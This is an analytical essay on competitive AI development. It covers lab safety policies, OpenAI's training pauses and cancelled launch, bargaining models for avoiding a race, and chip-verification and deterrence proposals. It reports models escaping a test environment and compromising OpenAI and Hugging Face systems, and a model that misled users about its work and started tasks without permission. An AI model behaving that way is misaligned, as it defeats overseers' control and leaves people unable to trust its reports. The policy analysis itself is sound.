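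People disagree about how much the revision changed. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, notes that Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in place, although the researchers' first reaction was rather negative. The original pledge was also less firm than it looked. In the forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity said that the policy had always warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. A reader replied in the comments that Anthropic staff had called the policy binding more than a dozen times. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that blaming competitive pressure left a lot out but "doesn't seem wrong".

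So the direct effect was on promises about future models rather than on the protection of existing ones. That still matters in a race, because a promise that a company can withdraw when its rivals do not follow gives those rivals little assurance and less reason to hold back in return.

### When does the new policy require a delay?

The revised policy replaces the old pledge with commitments that depend on what competitors do. They apply to "highly capable" models, which for now means roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress or replace Anthropic's whole research staff at a competitive cost.

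Anthropic will delay if it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The delay will last until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it instead has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

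Neither commitment applies when several companies are close together and at least one is careless, which is when competition puts the most pressure on safety. That situation is quite likely, given the gaps of only a few months Amodei described. Anthropic has not promised to pause in that situation, but it could still choose to, as an April revision spelled out. Its current policy says the company would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the commitments do not cover.

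Anthropic's commitments resemble the conditional play that Fernández Domingos and Han found, because Anthropic will match careful rivals and keeps its options open with careless ones. But Anthropic also promises to be careful when it is well ahead, even if its rivals are not careful. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, one company's restraint does the most good when that company is well ahead.

Competition can also spread precautions. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its 2023 policy. In May 2025, Anthropic activated stronger protections against the misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons, and it considered the burden reasonable. It now also promises a significant effort to match any rival's clearly better safeguard if the burden would be no greater than it was for the rival, though it won't necessarily delay a model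 to do so. This promise should help easy precautions spread, but it does much less for those that take months, which matter most in a race.

### Can testing keep up?

A fast race can weaken safety testing even if nobody decides to cut it. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to test whether its models could help people do dangerous biological work. The results were ambiguous, and Anthropic notes that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end. A company could test for as long as before and still know less about its newest model, because the results describe an older one.

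In October 2024, Anthropic also doubled the amount of improvement a model could accumulate before a full new assessment, from three months' worth to six. A company under pressure might do this to save time. Anthropic said the shorter interval had forced its teams to test often instead of thoroughly, which is also plausible. The change would be evidence of competitive pressure only if the assessments did not become more thorough afterwards.

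### OpenAI's pauses

In July, OpenAI found that its models had broken out of a test environment and compromised parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure and of Hugging Face's systems. It then slowed some of its most advanced work. As part of this, it paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on models it planned to release, according to *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*, a report in the Bulgarian newspaper Стандарт. OpenAI said it wanted to strengthen security, isolation and monitoring, and that it would slow down again if it could not keep enough control.

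A company that cared only about speed would not have paused, but the pause shows little about how much OpenAI would give up for safety. It was short, and in early September OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, which beat its competitors in a range of tests. In Gan's model, the risk of disaster barely falls even if every company delays by a month.

The attack on Hugging Face also gave OpenAI reasons to stop that would apply even to a company with no fear of an AI disaster. The attack had harmed another company as well as OpenAI's own systems, and a repeat could have brought lawsuits, lost customers and government action. These reasons are strongest for accidents that people can see and trace, so they give less protection against a danger that stays hidden until a model is much more powerful.

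OpenAI halted training again in September, this time for its most promising models. By then it was saying that such a halt put it at a real competitive disadvantage, so it accepted the delay knowing that rivals might gain from it. In both cases the company reacted to what its own systems had done. Its stated reasons don't suggest that it paused because a rival had, or that it waited for a rival to pause too. In the laboratory races, by contrast, each player's choices tended to follow the other's.

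### The model OpenAI did not release

OpenAI called off the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed tests of safety and alignment, including honesty, according to *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026). The model wrote better than its predecessors and handled long tasks better without human help. But InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026), relaying a report in *The Wall Street Journal*, says it misled users more often about what it had and hadn't done. The model also started tasks without permission and tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, who leads safety systems at OpenAI, said the model did not quite meet the company's standard.

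OpenAI gave up the release of a finished, more capable model while its rivals were still competing for customers, which is stronger evidence of restraint than a two-week pause. The decision also fits Rinehart's argument that competition can reward alignment. A model that lies about its work and exceeds its instructions is a worse product, and business customers might switch to a competitor, so competition may have helped stop the release.

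Other explanations also fit. Another failure would have been unusually damaging after the summer's incidents, and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on audits in the same month. OpenAI also already had a strong model on sale, GPT-6 Astra, released only a few weeks earlier. A company whose best product was falling behind would have found the same decision harder.

The faults found in GPT-6.1 Astra mattered for both sales and safety, so we can't tell from this case which concern decided the outcome. Shelving a model that customers liked, but that was dangerous in ways they would never notice, would be stronger evidence, because it would mean giving up sales for safety alone.

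Despite the cancellation, OpenAI plans to train GPT-6.1 Astra's base further with reinforcement learning to produce new GPT-6 models while it investigates what caused the faults, according to InfoCity, which also reports that the September halt in training did not cover Astra. How much time OpenAI loses therefore depends on how soon one of the new models passes the tests that Astra failed, and on whether the standard stays the same if a rival releases something better first.

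## Can the factions avoid the loss by agreeing to slow down or share?

When OpenAI paused its training, its rivals could keep going. An agreement could slow every faction at once, or promise each one a share of the prize so that winning matters less. Agreements between states are the hardest, because a government can bind the companies in its own country by law, but no higher authority can bind the United States and China.

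### Why a costly race leaves room for a deal

Because a race destroys part of the prize, rivals can usually find a split that leaves both better off than racing. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, made this argument about states considering war. In his example, two sides can either agree on how to divide $100 or fight over it. Fighting costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. It is therefore worth $30 to each side on average, so both do better with any split that gives each at least $31.

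An AI race carries a risk of disaster, *r*. Suppose each faction values resources in proportion to how much it gets, and gets nothing if it loses or if disaster strikes. If a faction's chance of winning is *p* when no disaster occurs, racing is worth *p*(1 − *r*) of the prize to it, and it should accept any larger share. Its rival needs more than (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*), which leaves the faction less than *p*(1 − *r*) + *r*. The range of shares that both sides prefer to racing therefore always has width *r*. With even odds and a 20% risk, both prefer any split between 40–60 and 60–40 to a race.

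The stronger side gets more in a compromise. A faction with an 80% chance of winning should hold out for at least a 64% share, so an even split won't satisfy it. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, accepts this inequality as unavoidable, although it offends most people's sense of fairness.

If the deal itself leaves a risk *r*₀, the room for bargaining shrinks to (*r* − *r*₀)/(1 − *r*₀). In one case in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a well-chosen delay of up to a year cut the risk from 75% to 47%. With those risks, two rivals would have 53% of the prize to bargain over, even though the deal would still be very dangerous.

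So far we have assumed that the loser gets nothing it values, which corresponds to an enmity of 1. At an enmity of 0.5, a faction values resources in its rival's hands half as much as its own. With even odds of winning and a 20% risk of disaster, each side should then accept as little as 20% of the prize, and the range of splits acceptable to both widens from 20 to 60 percentage points.

Disagreement about the danger narrows the range of splits that both factions will accept. If A sees no risk and B sees a 20% risk, A insists on at least half and B on at least 40%. Both will then accept only splits that give A between 50% and 60%, so the faction that worries less gets the better terms. A government therefore has a reason to play down the danger in negotiations, whatever it privately believes.

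### What a larger share is worth

Rivals may want to share even if the race carries no risk of disaster. Tomasik imagines deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems, racing against animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering in them. Each side has an even chance of getting everything, which it values at 100, so racing is worth 50. But they could agree to remove 60% of the suffering animals, mostly insects, and keep the large animals and the diversity of species that the ecologists care about most. Tomasik estimates that each side would then get 60 for certain.

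Rivals who want exactly the same things can also gain from sharing if extra resources matter less to them the more they have. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) supposes that the United States and China each control 10 units of resources. Whichever gains a decisive advantage will control 10,000, and the other will fall to 1. Each side values every tenfold increase equally, so going from 1 unit to 10 is worth as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. An even gamble between 10,000 units and 1 is then worth the same to each side as a certain 100, which is less than the 5,000 each would get from an even split.

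Agreement looks easy in this example partly because the governments quickly lose interest in extra resources. A government that valued each of the 10,000 units equally would do no better with an even split than by racing, unless racing was dangerous.

Some factions might prefer the gamble to an equal split. Tomasik describes an agent who thinks the value of a happy brain rises with the square of its size. To this agent, half the matter in the universe is worth only a quarter as much as all of it, so it would rather have a 50% chance of getting everything than be sure of half. If the gamble also carries a risk *r* of disaster, it is worth (1 − *r*)/2 of the value of all the matter, compared with 1/4 for the split. The split is better only if *r* exceeds 0.5.

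At even odds, these are the smallest shares a faction should accept instead of racing:

| Value rises with | No risk of disaster | 20% risk | 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The square root of its share | 25% | 16% | 6% |
| Its share | 50% | 40% | 25% |
| The square of its share | 71% | 63% | 50% |

A deal is possible if the two factions' minimums add up to less than 100%. At a 20% risk, two bottom-row factions can't agree on a split, but a bottom-row faction and a top-row faction could.

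Tomasik thinks such agents are rare. Fearon likewise doubts that many leaders would prefer a 50% chance of getting everything to a guaranteed half, and compares a leader who did to a compulsive gambler. He names Hitler as a possible example.

Even two gamblers needn't race, because they could toss a coin for the whole prize. Each would have the same chance of winning as in an evenly matched race, without the danger. Fearon notes that Mafia families have avoided wars by drawing lots for construction contracts. A lottery would also help if advanced AI couldn't be shared because only one faction could control it. But the loser would have to accept its loss while it could still race.

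### Why rivals miss a deal that suits both

A state may not know how strong its rival is. Suppose A has either an even chance of winning a race or, thanks to secret progress, an 80% chance. B can't tell which, and makes a single offer. If racing carries a 20% risk of disaster, a strong A won't accept less than 64% of the prize, but a weak A will settle for 40%. If B offers 64%, it keeps 36% for certain. If it offers 40%, it keeps 60% when A is weak, but a strong A refuses and races, which is worth 16% to B. B does better with the low offer as long as it thinks the chance that A is strong is less than about 55%. If that chance is 30%, B makes the low offer and there is a 30% chance of a race, even though both sides would have accepted a 64–36 split.

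A strong A can't prevent this by announcing its strength, because a weak A would make the same announcement to get a better offer. A strong A could show B its best system, but that might help B catch up. Fearon argues that lack of information alone doesn't explain war, since states could talk. He says the explanation must also include their reasons to conceal or exaggerate. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, many Russians looked down on Japan's army, and a historian whom Fearon quotes thought Japanese secrecy might be partly responsible for that view.

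Overconfidence can rule out any deal that both sides would accept. If each side thinks it has a 65% chance of winning and sees a 20% risk of disaster, each demands at least a 52% share, and the two shares add up to more than 100%. They could agree only if they thought the risk was above 23%.

A harder problem is that the winner could break its promise to share. Suppose A and B agree to halve the prize, and A then gains a decisive advantage. A could take everything, and B could no longer stop it. Forethought points out that sanctions and a damaged reputation would do little to deter a state that powerful. B can foresee this, so it may refuse the deal and race, or attack while it still can. Fearon explains preventive war in a similar way. A declining state attacks because its rival can't credibly promise not to exploit the strength it will gain, not merely because the rival is growing.

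Even rivals who trust each other may quarrel over the terms, and the race may continue while they do. Suppose A and B are equally likely to win, and the race carries a 20% risk of disaster. Each then has a 40% chance of winning safely, so both could gain from a deal that gives A between 40% and 60%. A would like 60%, and B would like A to have 40%. The more dangerous the race, the wider this range and the more they have to quarrel over. Money doesn't always settle such quarrels. Tomasik cites research which found that people become less willing to compromise on a sacred value when offered money, though they may trade it for a concession on another sacred value.

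A faction that expects to grow stronger may also want to wait before making a deal. Tomasik is reluctant to see the small movement against wild-animal suffering settle early for too little, but warns that waiting can backfire. Groupon turned down a $5.75 billion offer from Google in 2010 and was worth less than that by 2012.

Forethought argues that two great powers should settle early, because the gains from sharing are largest when neither knows who will win. In its example, an even split suits both sides only while each has at least about an 8% chance of winning. A leader with a 99% chance would insist on 91% of the prize. But the example leaves out the risk of disaster. If racing carries a 20% risk of disaster and the leader values resources in proportion to their amount, even a leader certain to beat its rival should be willing to give up as much as 20% of the prize to avoid a race.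 So while the shared danger lasts, a deal can remain possible even after the likely winner is known.

### Keeping rivals level

If neither side can get far enough ahead to ignore the other, neither has to trust a promise about what the winner will do. Forethought suggests that the rivals should grow in proportion to each other, with each ready to retaliate against small violations. This works if each can see the other's resources, both care enough about the future, and no single violation is decisive.

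How much a violation must improve a state's chance of winning to be worth making depends on the risk of disaster. Suppose an agreement gives each side half the prize and makes disaster impossible, while any violation starts a race with a 20% risk of disaster. By Aarne and Petrie's test for cheating, a state gains from a violation only if its chance of winning the race is above 62.5%, because 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5. An unnoticed violation that raises its chance from 50% to 60% isn't worth making, but one that raises it to 70% is.

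Rivals could also make a temporary agreement. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its members didn't know how valuable the continent's resources would prove. A short agreement needs less trust, but as it nears its end each side has a reason to race for a stronger position in the next negotiation.

Forethought also considers using AI to enforce a deal. Each power could hand part of its forces to AI systems built to punish violations, including its own, or the powers could jointly build an impartial, AI-controlled army. Forethought is more hopeful than not that some mix of such methods would work, but admits that leaders may find them too strange and untested. These methods also require powerful AI that reliably does what its builders intend. If people could already build such AI, the danger that makes an agreement so valuable would be much smaller.

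### Could inspectors find a hidden project?

Limiting speed and promising to stay level both depend on being able to catch cheats. Aarne and Petrie propose devices that would let states check what others do with AI chips. They describe how a state could still cheat by making powerful chips without the devices, stockpiling ordinary chips that the rules allow, or tampering with chips in a secret data centre.

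One proposal is to track chips from the factory onwards. An international body would monitor production, keep a register of chip factories and data centres, and test a random sample of finished devices. National intelligence agencies would look for anything it missed.

If inspectors test one device in a thousand, they have a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised devices. The chance rises to 99% for 5,000 devices and falls to about 10% for 100. Sampling is therefore much better at detecting preparations for a large secret training run than at protecting a finished model, because a thief might need to compromise only one device to steal it.

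States would also have to trust the devices themselves. Each might fear that the other had built in a secret weakness, and Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. Two blocs could each supply a security processor for the same chip, which would shut down if the processors' outputs didn't match. Aarne and Petrie hope this would only raise the cost of security from around 5% to 10% of the chip's price. They think a basic system could grow fairly quickly, but that a very high level of assurance would take time. Rivals only months apart might not have that time unless they first slowed down under weaker checks.

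### Sharing technology in return for restraint

A leader could try to pay the laggard to stop racing, but this deal also has a commitment problem. If the leader pays everything at once, the laggard can take the money and keep racing. If the leader pays in instalments, it can stop paying once it is too far ahead to catch, and a laggard that foresees this will refuse the deal.

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, suggest that the leader share some of its discoveries instead. In return, the laggard agrees not to pursue the most dangerous kind of technology. The leader has a continuing reason to keep its word because each shared discovery keeps the laggard close enough to resume racing. The two also avoid duplicating research, and the laggard can avoid repeating the leader's mistakes.

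In Stafford and Trager's model, such a bargain can hold even when neither side can perfectly monitor the other. But when the rewards for coming first are high, the bargain prevents a race only if the gap between the rivals is neither too small nor too large. A laggard that is far behind can't pressure the leader into sharing, while one that is nearly level presumably has too good a chance of winning to give up the race.

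A historical example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which nuclear states help others with civilian nuclear power in return for a promise not to seek weapons. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have. Civilian help seems to have influenced countries such as Egypt and Ukraine, though protection by nuclear-armed allies discouraged others. Critics worry that the help has spread weapons technology.

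That worry is more serious for AI, because the same general system may be able to both run a factory and plan a cyberattack. The leader would have to find discoveries to share that were valuable enough to persuade the laggard to hold back, but of little use for building the systems it wanted the laggard to avoid. Even then, as *Safety Not Guaranteed* warned, a little help could tempt a laggard that is hopelessly behind to gamble.

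### Threatening sabotage

Rivals that can't keep a promise might still deter each other. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence called *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*. If one state seemed close to a decisive advantage, its rivals would disable its AI project, for instance with a cyberattack or a strike on its data centres. Because states would expect this, none would try to gain such an advantage.

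Forethought compares such vulnerability to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences so that neither superpower could attack without fear of retaliation. If each side can disable the other's AI, a faction needs a much larger lead before cheating is worthwhile. In the example above, it needs a 62.5% chance of winning. If its chance were 90% without interference, sabotage that works 40% of the time would cut it to 54%.

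But sabotage deters a state only if its rival can find the project in time. Forethought fears that mutual deterrence would be too fragile, because a state might secretly assemble what it needs to break away. A state must also judge when a rival is close enough to justify an attack. If it acts too early, it may start a war over an ordinary commercial system, and if it waits too long, its threat no longer works. Katzke and Futerman count the risk of such an attack among the reasons not to race.

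A threat of sabotage can also encourage a state to hide or spread out its data centres, which makes any later agreement harder to verify. Sabotage therefore works better as a penalty for breaking known limits, which inspectors can check, than as a substitute for limits.

### What existed by December 2026

The most formal step so far is the White House Accord, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The companies promise to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and prevent them from hacking other systems. Each company will have an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to make sure the company fixes any problems.

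The Accord does not limit how fast the companies develop AI, and it sets no penalties. All six signatories are American, so it gives no assurance to or about China. An outside auditor could find weaknesses that a company missed or preferred to ignore. But according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the government has not appointed a common auditor and there is no single method of testing, so one company's results may mean little to another. Gan adds that the companies needn't publish their results.

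Officials from the government's AI task force have since met the signatories and set a deadline for the external auditor, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The task force, known as the Super Intelligence Force, must also report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days of its creation on 4 October, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The report is therefore due around the start of February 2027. The Accord's text allows that its steps might later become law, but even then each company would be free to choose its speed.

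Amodei's proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier* goes further, calling for outside evaluators who work inside the companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to having such evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators don't slow anyone down by themselves, but they could discover an unreleased model that rivals would otherwise only suspect exists, which would help any later limit hold.

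The United States and China have also agreed to a dialogue on AI. Talks may help each government judge how seriously the other takes the danger, which rivals have reason to misrepresent. But Trump rejected any global regulation at the Shenzhen summit in November, so a binding limit looked distant. Amodei's insistence that authoritarian states must not build AI first also makes a deal harder, because if the United States kept its lead, China would need a reason to believe that it would get an acceptable share later.

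| Step | Does it limit speed? | Does it bind rivals? | Can others check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* letter | No | No | It creates no duty to check |
| Amodei's proposal | Only if companies agree on a pace | No, two companies have promised one part | Partly, through evaluators inside the companies |
| White House Accord | No | No, it is voluntary | Partly, through each company's auditor |
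| US–China dialogue | No | No | It sets no limit to check |

None of the four is a common rule. One company could still slow down alone, but in Gan's model that achieves much less than applying the same limit to all three companies.

### Does pacing protect the companies in front?

When a leading company calls for a slower pace, people may suspect that it wants to keep its lead. Gan's model partly supports this suspicion. If every company slows down equally, a company six months behind stays six months behind. Gan's common rule is also the one that is best for the companies rather than for the public, and the model leaves out prices.

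Competition law treats agreements between rivals with suspicion for similar reasons. Gan notes that the Accord's regular meetings to set standards may raise antitrust concerns, even though the companies agreed only on safety controls. US guidance calls for judging joint work on standards case by case. Gan would distinguish limits on research from agreements about prices or output, but doesn't claim that an antitrust exemption would be harmless.

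The danger a rule addresses can be real even if the rule benefits the leaders, but the objection is a reason to design the rule carefully. A limit that exempts smaller developers until they approach dangerous capabilities would protect the leaders less than expensive requirements for everyone would. A government could also set the limit itself instead of leaving it to the companies.

A ceiling on capability would protect the leaders even less than an equal limit on speed, because followers could catch up while the leader waited. Accepting a ceiling would therefore be better evidence that a leading company cared about the danger. But the companies might then be equally advanced when the ceiling rose or the agreement ended, and in the 2013 model, rivals who know they are equally advanced take the fewest precautions.
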